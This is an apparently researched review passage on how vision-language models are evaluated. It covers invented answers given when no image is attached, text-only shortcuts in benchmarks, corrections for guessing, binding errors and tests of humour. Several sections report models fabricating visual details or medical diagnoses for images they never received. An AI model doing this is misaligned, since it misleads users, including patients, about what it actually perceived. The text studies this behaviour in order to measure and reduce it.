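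The wording of the prompt greatly affects the results. When Asadi and colleagues added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Models reported the missing image more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces, until the prompt stated that there was one attachment. The medical prompts contained the same false statement. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar test in which the company removed the images from a benchmark of questions about charts. GPT-5.2 Thinking seemed more likely than its predecessors to make up an answer, but OpenAI traced part of this to prompts with strict requirements such as "Only output an integer", which prevent a model that obeys them from reporting that the chart is missing.

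Phantom-0 measures how a model behaves when the image is absent. A model could invent an X-ray whenever none arrives and still read every real one correctly. The behaviour is still dangerous, because a patient whose upload fails may receive a diagnosis instead of an error message. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes the behaviour to ordinary training, which never covers questions whose image is blank or wrong and so does not discourage a model from answering as if it had filled in a likely picture. Training on such cases eliminated mirages on blank images. The remaining mirages occurred mostly when the model received a real image of the right kind but not the one the question was about, such as the wrong scan. The trained models also declined to answer questions about some valid images.

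### Benchmark scores without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues then gave four models the questions from six established benchmarks, three general and three medical, without the images. They define the mirage score as a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The average for each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

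The prompts gave models no option to decline, and for five of the six benchmarks they required exactly one answer. The results are therefore poor evidence of dishonesty, but this is a reasonable way to test how well models can answer from the text alone. The prompts also named the benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two medical benchmarks with the name than without it. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models have learned patterns specific to particular datasets, and have perhaps seen some of the test questions, because all of this material is on the public internet.

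Their most striking result concerns ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test. It had learned which answers tend to go with which questions, and the radiologists presumably had no such training.

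Researchers usually check whether questions can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks with this instruction than when the missing image went unmentioned. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects, it scored lower with the instruction in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model that behaves as though it had an image draws on patterns that it does not use when told to guess. A simpler explanation is that models try less hard once they are allowed to guess. Either way, benchmark designers who filter questions by asking models to guess will leave in many that can be solved without the image. MMMU-Pro's designers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve, yet three frontier models still answered 45% to 50% of it correctly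 without the images.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

The mirage score overstates how much a model knows without the images, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 60% with the images and 45% without them. Its mirage score is 45/60, or 0.75. If every question has four options, random guessing scores 25%, so the model is 35 points above chance with the images and 20 points above chance without them. It therefore keeps 20/35, or 57%, of its above-chance accuracy when the images are removed.

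This correction follows from a simple model of guessing. Suppose someone knows the answers to a share p of the questions and picks at random on the rest, with a probability c of being right. Their accuracy is a = p + (1 − p)c, which rearranges to p = (a − c)/(1 − c). Dividing the p without images by the p with images cancels the 1 − c and leaves

(accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c).

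*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula and sets c to zero for questions without answer options. The correction can greatly change how benchmarks compare. A small Qwen model had uncorrected ratios of 0.83 on BLINK, a test of basic visual perception, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. After correction, the ratios were 0.27 and 0.66, which indicates that the images mattered far more on BLINK.

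Asadi and colleagues give counts for MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, that allow the same correction for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 49.2% of questions correctly without images and 65.9% with them, so the correction lowers its ratio from 0.75 to 0.64. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% and 77.8%, and its ratio falls from 0.49 to 0.31. Its scores also conflict with the paper's claim that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model on every benchmark, since images added 39.9 points. The counts may come from a separate run, but they suggest that Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, depended on images a good deal more than the paper's headline result implies.

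The right value for c is not always obvious. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) asked Llama 3.2 Vision whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. When they cropped the images at random, accuracy fell from 44.5% to 34.4% with one prompt wording and from 41.3% to 38.0% with another. Random choice among the three labels would score 33%, but always answering "contradiction", the most common label, would score 38.8%. Under the second wording, the model scored only 2.5 points above that higher baseline even with whole images, so it had little accuracy above the baseline to lose when the image was removed.

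Luck also makes it hard to identify which questions are faulty. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined MMStar, whose designers had removed questions that models could answer without the image. On 303 of its 1,500 questions (20.2%), a pool of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it. But when the audit replaced the answers given without the image with answers unrelated to the questions, accuracy still tied on 17.0% of questions. Chance could therefore account for all but about 3 percentage points of the 20.2%.

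B-Clean, the remedy that Asadi and colleagues propose, has the same weakness. It works as follows:

1. Run every model under comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and delete whatever it can answer too.
4. Compare the models, now with images, on what is left.

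With three models and without its optional step, B-Clean deleted 74% to 77% of the questions in the three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues cleaned. If three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a five-option benchmark even if every question required the image. Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are valid only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

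On MMMU-Pro, none of the three models had correctly answered any of the 428 remaining questions without the images. With the images they scored 67% to 73%, which they could hardly have done by ignoring them. On the 240 remaining questions from MicroVQA, a five-option test about microscope images, they scored only 15% to 23%, about what random choice would give. Some of that drop comes from the selection, since B-Clean keeps only the questions where a guess from the text goes wrong. Even so, the microscope images seem to have helped very little on these questions.

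### Blurring the image by degrees

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested three open models of modest size, two versions of Qwen2.5-VL and one of LLaVA, on twelve benchmarks. They blurred each image at seven increasing strengths, the strongest of which makes the outlines of objects indistinguishable. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it matched the answer to the sharp image at every level, so an answer that changed and later reverted did not count. This rule is meant to exclude chance matches. Random guesses on a yes/no question would match the original answer half the time at a single level, but only once in 128 times at all seven.

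On average, 32% of the smaller Qwen model's answers stayed the same at every blur level, compared with 29% of the larger one's and 48% of LLaVA's. Checking only the strongest blur would have given 49%, 45% and 58%. The clearest case is RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in the picture. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, not much better than chance, but about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues conclude that benchmarks give credit to many answers that do not depend on the detail the blur removes.

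The RePOPE figures have another possible explanation. An unchanged answer is the same one the model gave for the sharp image, so the 93.3% is also the model's accuracy on those questions with sharp images. A model might read sharp images well but answer "no" whenever it can't make anything out. If such a model were given 200 questions, 100 of them with the correct answer "yes", and got 93 right in each half, it would answer "no" to 100 of the sharp images, 93 times correctly. Under heavy blur it would answer "no" to everything, so those 100 answers would stay the same and still be 93% correct, while its overall accuracy would drop to 50%. This is close to the RePOPE result, yet the model used every sharp image. The coin-flip calculation does not rule this out, because it assumes a fresh guess at each blur level and not a fixed default. Separating the unchanged answers into "yes" and "no"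 would show which explanation is right.

Zhou and colleagues also caution that a stable answer may be justified if enough evidence survives the blur. For example, brown shapes on a green field still suggest cattle. They also covered a quarter, then half, then three quarters of each image with grey squares. Between 48% and 65% of answers stayed the same throughout, but an object can easily be in the part that remains visible. The responses to a question about what some cows are eating are more telling. The larger Qwen model answered hay at every level of blur, although the correct answer was grains, and its explanations shifted from what the picture showed to the general fact that cows eat hay. The language prior probably determined this answer from the start, since the model was wrong even when the picture was sharp.

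Without the images, the three models scored 34% to 38% across the twelve benchmarks, compared with 55% to 68% with them. Zhou and colleagues also study how visual information gains or fails to gain influence inside these models, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) searches internal states for signs of mirages. Both belong with the evidence from inside the models.

### Faulty benchmarks or faulty models

The program that scored highest on the chest X-ray test in *Mirage* cannot process images. It did well because the questions are predictable, so its score is not evidence about what GPT-5 does with an X-ray. Radiologists also scored lower than the program, which doesn't mean that they can't see. Some readers nevertheless took *Mirage* as a verdict on the models. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited the X-ray result as a sign that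 something is deeply wrong. He argued that architects, film editors and others whose work needs visual understanding are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques. Asadi and colleagues are more careful than Marcus. They don't claim that models never use images, only that current tests often cannot distinguish seeing an image from good inference without it.

There is plenty of evidence that the benchmarks don't always test whether a model uses the image. *MMGist* (2026) found that models reading only the text answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a test about school science diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. It attributes this to questions whose wording or options make only one answer plausible, and to questions that ask for a fact the model already knows. Even a model that perceived images perfectly would keep its score on these questions without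 the image, so the result doesn't count against the model.

The same model can rely on images much more for some questions than for others. Ye and colleagues found that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, kept about three quarters of its accuracy without images on ordinary questions from a training collection, even though these had no answer options to guess from. When it had to find a named point on a plot and read off its coordinates, its accuracy without images was zero. Models also lost 34 to 61 percentage points of accuracy without images on the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, whose questions were generated from the images.

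Faulty benchmarks explain only part of the problem. Phantom-0 questions cannot be answered without their images, so the correct reply is that there is no image. A model that learned to rely on text during training may also do so when the image matters, as the answer about the hay suggests.

Stronger models have since been tested on questions that are much harder to answer without the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about photographs and videos that people find easy, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The questions have no answer options, and an answer must satisfy every item on a checklist. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models tested, scored 53.6%, against 93.1% for people. Without the pictures and videos it scored 6.6%, and it answered only four of the 522 questions correctly on all three attempts. Most of the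 questions it got right had two possible answers, so it could have guessed them.

The 6.6% is not directly comparable with a mirage score, since Guo and colleagues told the blind model to say so if it lacked information, and not to guess. GPT-5.1's drop when Asadi and colleagues asked it to guess suggests that such wording can lower a score. Despite the instruction, GPT-6 Astra still invented details. Asked how a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing had formed, it blamed a flash flood and cited exposed roots and uprooted trees from a picture it had never received. But wording alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 53.6% to 6.6%, so most of the model's correct answers must have depended on something it saw. The test doesn't show how much of the picture it needed, because removing everything cannot detect a model that answers a question about several images from only one of them.

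## Tests that require details to be combined

A model that has recorded only a list of what is in the desk photograph (brown, green, plant, mug) cannot work out whether the plant is brown and the mug green, or the other way round. Taking the picture away would not expose this weakness, because the model does much better with the list than with nothing. Researchers instead use tests in which every detail stays visible and the answer depends on how the details relate. Examples include swapped captions, overlapping circles, animals with an extra leg and sets of several photographs. Models from 2024 failed many of these tests badly. Models from 2026 have nearly solved some but still do poorly on others, which is a useful clue to what caused the failures.

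### Swapped captions

Tristan Thrush and colleagues published Winoground in 2022. It has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A system like CLIP scores how well each caption fits each image, so every example produces four scores. The system earns a text point if it prefers the right caption for both images, and an image point if it prefers the right image for both captions. It earns the group point only if it earns the other two, which requires both correct pairings to outscore both incorrect ones. A system that scored at random would earn the text point a quarter of the time, the image point a quarter of the time, and the group point one time in six, because the top two of the four scores can be any of six pairs and only one is correct.

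The first systems did worse than that. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, reports that their accuracy on the strict measure was below 10% and that models often found the right objects but swapped their roles. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), CLIP got the text point on 31.25% of examples, the image point on 11% and the group point on 8.75%. The figures for SigLIP 2-Giant, a newer encoder of the same kind, were 38.75%, 17% and 13.25%.

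A system can score below chance if it barely distinguishes the captions but rates one image higher overall. Suppose it gives the first image 0.31 with its own caption and 0.30 with the other, and gives the second image 0.27 with its own caption and 0.26 with the other. It earns the text point because each image scores slightly higher with its own caption, but it misses the image point because the first image scores higher with both captions. An encoder that registers words and objects but mostly ignores word order would produce scores like these.

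Winoground is less useful for judging current models. Thrush and colleagues designed it for systems that score pairings of images and captions. It has only 400 examples, so the two-point gap between the group scores of CLIP and the smaller SigLIP 2 amounts to eight examples. The survey reports measurable but limited gains for GPT-4V. In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published results for its Qwen3.5 models on more than 40 visual benchmarks, but did not include Winoground.

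### Which colour goes with which shape

Cognitive scientists call the same difficulty the binding problem. A system that uses the same set of features for every object has to keep track of which features belong to which object. For example, a system might have four numbers, for red, green, square and circle, and represent a scene by adding up its objects. A green square is (0, 1, 1, 0) and a red circle is (1, 0, 0, 1), so a picture of both is (1, 1, 1, 1). A red square and a green circle have the same sum. Even if each number corresponded perfectly to its word, the system could not tell which shape was red, so closer agreement between its visual and linguistic representations would not help.

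People also make this mistake when they see objects too briefly to attend to each one. Shown a green square and a red circle, they sometimes report a red square, which psychologists call an illusory conjunction. With more time, they avoid the mistake by attending to the objects one at a time.

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem* (2024), Campbell, Rane and colleagues argued that vision-language models fail for the same reason. They gave GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a standard search task with between 4 and 50 distracting shapes. When the target was a green circle among red circles, all four models had perfect accuracy regardless of the number of circles. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, no single feature distinguished it. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially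 as the number of objects increased.

The counting results are also consistent with this. The models counted up to five objects accurately but did much worse with six or more, close to the limit of four to six that people can take in at a glance. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked alike.

To measure this, Campbell and colleagues counted feature triplets. A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model shown these objects may wrongly report a yellow X. This could happen if the model finds an object by one of its features and then reads off the rest. "Green" would identify a single object if only one were green, but here it matches both the X and the triangle, and "triangle" also matches the yellow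 object. Sparse scenes also have fewer chances for this error, since five objects contain 10 sets of three and 15 objects contain 455.

The models then had to list every object in scenes of 8 to 15 shapes. They made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets. Errors also rose with the number of objects, so triplets don't fully explain them.

Campbell and colleagues argue that these binding errors suggest models build their representations out of reusable parts. A system with a separate unit for every combination, such as one for red squares and another for green squares, would never mix up colours and shapes. But with eight colours and eight shapes it would need 64 units instead of 16, and nothing it learned about red squares would carry over to red triangles. If models do use reusable parts, that would be evidence against Block's lookup table, which has no parts to mix up. Training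 a model heavily on crowded scenes could also be a bad way to fix the errors, if the model learned to cope by giving up the reusable parts. However, a model could lose track of shapes in crowded scenes for some other reason, and its errors would then not be evidence of reusable parts.

### Overlapping circles and crossing lines

The best-known demonstration of such failures is BlindTest, introduced in *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024). Its seven tasks use plain lines and shapes, and people should get them entirely right. The paper tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

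| Task | Random guessing | Average of four models, 2024 | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings (0, 1 or 2) of two lines | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Decide whether two circles overlap or touch | 50% | 87% | 94% |
| Name the letter that a red oval surrounds | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count interlocking circles, as in the Olympic logo | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| The same with pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
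| Count squares nested inside one another | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count the paths between two stations on a simple map | 33% | 49% | 58% |

The models averaged 58.07% overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 77.84%. The 87% for two circles includes lucky guesses, and correcting for them using the formula with c at 50% gives (0.87 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 74%, as the share of images in which the models could tell the answer.

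Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues compare the models to a person with blurry vision making educated guesses, but GPT-4o did very well on opticians' charts, which show separate symbols. The models could read a word and recognize a red oval perfectly, yet struggled to say which letter the oval was around. Changing the image size made little difference to the line-crossing results, but spacing mattered a great deal. Some models came close to 100% once the shapes were far enough apart, and Claude 3 Sonnet gained 63 points on counting circles. Probing also showed that the encoders of two small open models retained enough information for the tasks checked, so the fault lies later in the process.

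These scores are now out of date. In Qwen's 2026 results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85.5% on BlindTest, GPT-5-mini 75.8% and the fairly small Qwen3.5-27B 96.9%. Overlapping circles are therefore no longer an example of something that vision-language models inherently cannot see.

But the improvement may be narrower than it looks. A short program can draw images like those in BlindTest, so developers can produce as many similar training examples as they like. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills that children pick up early, the same Qwen3.5-27B scored 34.8% without image tools. Larger models also had trouble with it. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026) lists 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

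### Counting what should not be there

A picture of a chicken with three legs is difficult for a different reason. The 2024 models could count well beyond three objects, and the picture need not be crowded. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced VLMBias, a test built from 1,392 images like this. They include birds and mammals with an extra leg, the Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, a chessboard with a piece missing, game boards with rows added or removed, and flags with stars or stripes added or removed. Others are optical illusions altered so that the familiar answer is wrong. The questions use neutral wording, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

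Five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered images, their counting accuracy averaged 17.05%, with 1.01% for birds with an extra leg and 0.44% for car logos.

The models' wrong answers matter because a model that perceives images poorly should miscount in both directions, while one that relies on its expectations should keep giving the familiar number. Vo and colleagues report a bias rate, the share of answers that match the familiar fact, here "two" for any bird. *CounterCount* (2026), a later test of counting in edited images, similarly sorts answers into correct, biased and other errors.

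The evidence from VLMBias favours expectations as the explanation. Adding the subject's name to the image, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points. Masking out the background raised it by 21 points, probably because a shoe or a farmyard suggests what the object ought to look like. Expectations can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of circles per cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell. The grids were new, so the models could not have memorized them, but the models still often gave the number that fit the pattern.

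Accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% as models generated more reasoning text, then declined as they generated even more. The decline suggests that hasty first guesses are not the only problem. A model that recognizes a chicken can reason at length about chickens without looking at the legs again.

The best of the five models, o4-mini, averaged 20.25%. Newer models still make mistakes on images like these. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system that automatically generates difficult visual tests. Its images include a chair with five legs and a laboratory with a toaster where the microscope should be. Lan and colleagues kept only the questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong, and people then checked that the images and answers were valid.

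Six recent models averaged 22.6% on the resulting benchmark. This average doesn't measure how often models fail on unusual images, because Lan and colleagues selected questions for failure. More interestingly, the failures transferred across models. Claude 4.6, the best of the six, scored 31.3% overall and only 17% on counting parts, although the questions had been chosen because a different company's model failed them. Models that have learned the same facts about objects such as chairs seem to make the same mistakes about them. The problem also extends beyond generated images, since real photographs of objects with unusual numbers of parts were about as hard for the model used to filter the questions.

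### Several images, one of which is enough

Questions about several photographs can test whether a model combines details, but many can be answered from one photograph alone. "What has changed on this desk since last month?" requires both pictures. The statement "both pictures show a dog" can be judged false from the first picture if it has no dog in it.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, checked how common this is across 32,688 questions from 19 public benchmarks. They first removed 545 questions that four open models all answered correctly from one of the images, whatever the order of the answer options. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the rest independently. Each model answered from the text alone, then with all the images, and named the single image that would be enough, if there was one. A person settled disagreements.

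One image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%, a total of 24.2%. For MaRVL, a benchmark of statements about pairs of pictures, the total was 55.8%. These shares are low estimates because Cho and colleagues did not count questions that test finding the right image or page. The audit is imperfect, but two human reviewers who checked a sample of 1,000 questions agreed with its verdicts about as often (82.6%) as they agreed with each other (82.3%).

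To see what models do with such questions, Cho and colleagues turned images grey. They compared accuracy with every image grey, with one image visible (averaged over which one) and with all images visible, and calculated a recovery ratio:

ρ = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with text only) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with text only)

Suppose a model scores 30% from the text alone, 61% with one image and 70% with all the images. All the images together add 40 points and one image adds 31, so ρ is 31/40, or 0.78. If the model scored 37% with one image, ρ would be 7/40, or 0.18. The formula has the same form as the correction for guessing, with the text-only score in place of the chance score.

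Cho and colleagues found that the median ratio for 23 open models was 0.78 on questions that the audit had removed and 0.18 on questions that it had kept. When they replaced the hidden images with unrelated images instead of grey ones, the medians were 0.65 and 0.14.

The gap mostly confirms that the audit worked, since it removed questions that could be answered with one image or none. It also shows how misleading an ordinary multi-image score can be, because a model that cannot combine images could still get most of the credit on the removed questions. A low ratio does not quite prove that a question requires combining images. In some of the kept questions, the model must find the one relevant image among several, and an image chosen at random will usually be the wrong one.

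The wrong answers are better evidence about the models. For each kept question, Cho and colleagues recorded each model's answers when it saw each image alone. Of the wrong answers the models gave with all the images visible, 84.6% from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 81.1% from GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and 75.4% from Qwen3.5-9B matched one of the same model's single-image answers.

Some of this overlap is inevitable. If a question has three wrong options and the model chose two of them in the one-image trials, a random wrong answer would match two times out of three. Averaged over the questions, chance was between 46% and 53%. A model might also repeat an answer it prefers regardless of the image. Leaving out answers that matched the text-only answer reduced the matches to between 66% and 69%, compared with 46% to 52% expected by chance. The language prior therefore explains part of the effect, but much of it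 remains. In all 31 open models that Cho and colleagues checked, wrong answers matched one-image answers more often than chance.

The model may have ignored the other images, but it could also have misread one image the same way each time and kept that misreading after seeing the others. In either case, the model did not use the extra images to correct the error.

ASTERISM consists of 18,700 questions, some rewritten so that answering them requires more than one image. A harder subset, ASTERISM-Lite, contains the 400 questions that were hardest for open models, each checked by hand. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on this subset with 67.9%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 64.1% and GPT-6 Astra with 62.8%. There is no human score for the subset, but reviewers answered 94% of the rewritten questions correctly before they saw the official answers. Open models did worse on questions that require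 merging information from several images than on questions that require comparing images. Cho and colleagues also propose a training method, CICA, that is meant to discourage models from answering from one image.

### Looking at one thing at a time

People take longer over crowded scenes. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, used this to predict where models would fail. They treated the time people needed for a task as a measure of how much step-by-step attention it demands, and compared it with the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL on the same task.

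There were three kinds of task. In the geometry task, five of six drawings follow a rule, such as two lines being parallel, and the aim is to find the one that doesn't. The counting task has up to eight shapes, which may overlap or share a colour. The rotation task is to decide whether a turned letter is the same as another or its mirror image. The models tended to be less accurate where people took longer. The correlations were −0.73, −0.97 and −0.88, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. As the tasks got harder, human accuracy fell much less than the models', so the gap widened.

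By itself, this is weaker evidence than it sounds. People take longer on any difficult task, and a model could fail at difficult tasks for many reasons. The correlation for rotation is also based on only about ten angles. Budny and colleagues also gave models some means of working step by step, and those results are more informative because the approach worked in some conditions but not in others.

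Models trained to reason in text scored 99.7% on counting when the shapes were apart and each had its own colour, but they did not improve significantly when the shapes overlapped. This makes sense if text reasoning lists the objects in a scene by name, which works only when each name picks out one object. OpenAI's o3, which could crop and rotate images, was nearly perfect at the rotation task and counted separate shapes with 100% accuracy, but it did no better than the baseline on overlapping shapes. When two shapes overlap by 60% to 80%, a crop around one also contains most of the other.

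So tools help when they can turn the task into an easier one. Campbell and colleagues found that splitting up the image had a similar effect without tools. They showed models a source pair of shapes and two other pairs, and asked which of the two had the same relations as the source, such as "same shape, different colour". GPT-4V listed every feature correctly in 85% of trials when all the shapes were in one image, and in 100% when each pair had its own image.

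Tools have also raised scores on newer tests, by very different amounts. According to Qwen, letting Qwen3.5-27B write and run code on images raised its score from 89.0% to 93.7% on V\*, which tests finding small details in large pictures. Its score rose from 34.8% to 44.6% on BabyVision, and from 42.3% to 59.8% on TIR-Bench, which is built around the use of image tools. Vo and colleagues note that OpenAI claims 90% on BlindTest for o3 and o4-mini with cropping and zooming. Both models did badly on VLMBias. Vo and colleagues found that models use their tools too little on that test, which they attribute to overconfidence, as when a model is already sure that chickens have two legs.

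### Eyesight, attention or understanding

None of these explanations covers every failure. Poor eyesight does not fit the BlindTest results well, because the models read separate symbols perfectly and their results hardly change when the image is larger. A lack of step-by-step attention better explains the effects of crowding, shared features and overlap. It does not explain the failure on the three-legged chicken, since three legs are few enough to take in at a glance. The language prior, or a similar visual expectation, better explains that failure.

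Whether these failures show a lack of understanding depends partly on how we judge similar mistakes in people. We still assume that someone who mistakenly reports a red square after a brief glimpse knows what "red" means. Similarly, if a model handles a relation correctly once each pair of objects has its own image, it already had the concept but wasn't getting the right details. Many of the failures are of this kind. Language models also solve many analogies written out as text, which suggests the same explanation.

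Poor perception does not explain one result from Campbell and colleagues. Gemini Ultra 1.5 listed every feature of every shape correctly in all 200 trials, both with one image and with several, so it had perceived the shapes adequately and bound the colours to the right ones. It also identified the relation between two shapes 84% of the time. Yet it chose the matching pair in only 56% of trials with a single image and 60% with separate images, when guessing would give 50%. This is one of the clearest cases of a model listing features without integrating them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right pair every time, so even then the failure was not common to all vision-language models.

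## Tests of jokes, metaphors and other implied meaning

Working out which shape is red, or comparing several photographs, only requires a model to report what the images show. Jokes, memes and visual metaphors demand more, because someone can describe one perfectly and still miss its point. *MetaphorStar* (Zhang, Niu and Li, 2026) gives a wilted plant on an office desk as an example of an everyday visual metaphor. If models list features without reaching a coherent interpretation, they should do badly on such material, typically by getting the details right and the conclusion wrong.

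*Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu et al., 2026), a survey of research on visual humour, sorts existing tests into recognition, interpretation and generation. In a recognition test, the model classifies a picture as sarcastic or not, or identifies whom a meme portrays as the villain. A correct label is weak evidence of understanding, since the model may have learned that a particular meme template usually goes with sarcasm. In an interpretation test, the model has to identify the joke or message. A written explanation is the most direct evidence of a coherent interpretation, but somebody has to judge it. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but a model can sometimes eliminate the wrong options without working out the joke or message.

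Generation tests ask a model to produce a caption or a picture. It is hard to succeed without some grasp of the idea, but a model can fail for other reasons. In *Blending Concepts* (2026), eleven image generators drew visual metaphors. They averaged 67.9% when the metaphor merged two things into one object and 69.2% when it placed them side by side. They did worse when one thing had to replace another in an otherwise unchanged scene, which *Blending Concepts* attributes to trouble with precise local changes. This is mostly a drawing problem, so the lower scores are poor evidence of how well a model interprets pictures.

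### Scores on seven benchmarks

Liang and colleagues ran ten open models on seven published benchmarks, using each benchmark's original prompts, and compared their results with GPT-4o's. The human scores come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a panel on a manga page | 99.2% | not given |
| Recognize the background of a manga panel | 97.6% | not given |
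| Count the characters in a manga panel | 95.2% | not given |
| Infer the next manga panel | 64.3% | not given |
| Detect dark humour in a meme | 66.4% | not given |
| Detect humour in an image (HumorDB) | 74.7% | 85.0% |
| Choose the moral of a comic (YesBut) | 84.7% | 91.3% |
| Choose the title of a comic (YesBut) | 83.3% | 97.5% |
| Choose the caption of a New Yorker cartoon | 82.3% | 94.0% |
| Fill in a missing phrase about a meme (MemeQA) | 60.4% | 81.9% |

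The manga results fit the claim that models recognise the parts of an image but miss their combined meaning. The best models find panels and count characters almost perfectly but often fail to infer what happens next. Liang and colleagues group next-panel inference with the recognition tasks, although it requires inference. Their broader conclusion, that interpretation is the bottleneck, is less well supported. Detecting dark humour is a recognition task, yet the best score on it is 18 points lower than the best score for choosing a comic's moral. The tasks also differ in difficulty and prompts, and Liang and colleagues warn that the results are not a controlled comparison.

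Some of the scores probably reflect the test procedure. Gemma 4 31B counted characters correctly 12.9% of the time, while a much smaller LLaVA model scored 93.8%. InternVL3.5-38B also scored 12.9%, against 90.0% for a slightly smaller model from the same family. These low scores seem more likely to come from the scoring software rejecting the format of the answers than from an inability to count up to three characters.

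The models tested are also modest. The open ones have between 7 and 38 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, from 2024, still has the best score on New Yorker captions. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher than the ordinary version on dark humour (66% to 49%) but lower on next-panel inference (33% to 49%) and MemeQA (38% to 50%).

### How a true-false score can fall to zero

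Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 models on cartoons, posters, paintings and other pictures with an implied message. In one format, the model judges a series of statements about each picture as true or false. They intended this to be the easiest format, but LLaVA-1.5 scored 0% on it and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 58%, compared with Gemini's 76% on multiple choice.

A model almost certainly gets credit for a picture on the true-false test only if it judges every statement about that picture correctly. The test has 492 statements about 50 pictures, or about ten per picture. All 25 true-false scores in the main comparison are even percentages, as expected if each picture is worth two percentage points. If each statement counted separately, odd and even percentages would be about equally common, and the chance of 25 even ones would be roughly one in 33 million. Scoring by picture would also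 explain the score of 0%. Random guessing would get about half of the statements right, so 0% on 492 separately scored statements would be extremely unlikely, but guessing would get every statement right for only about one picture in a thousand.

Under this rule, the 58% score understates how well Gemini judged single statements. It made no mistakes on 29 of the 50 pictures. If its errors were spread randomly over the statements, it judged about 95% of them correctly, since 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.6. If the errors were concentrated in a few hard pictures, its accuracy on single statements was lower. Zhang and colleagues see a severe deficiency in leading models. But the statements cover plain visual facts as well as the message, so a model loses as much credit for missing one small detail in a cartoon as for missing the point.

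The multiple-choice questions use a different scoring rule and a different set of 50 pictures, so the gap between 58% and 76% does not measure anything in the model. With only 50 pictures, small differences mean little. The best model that Zhang and colleagues trained scored 78% on multiple choice, one picture more than Gemini.

### When a model marks the answers

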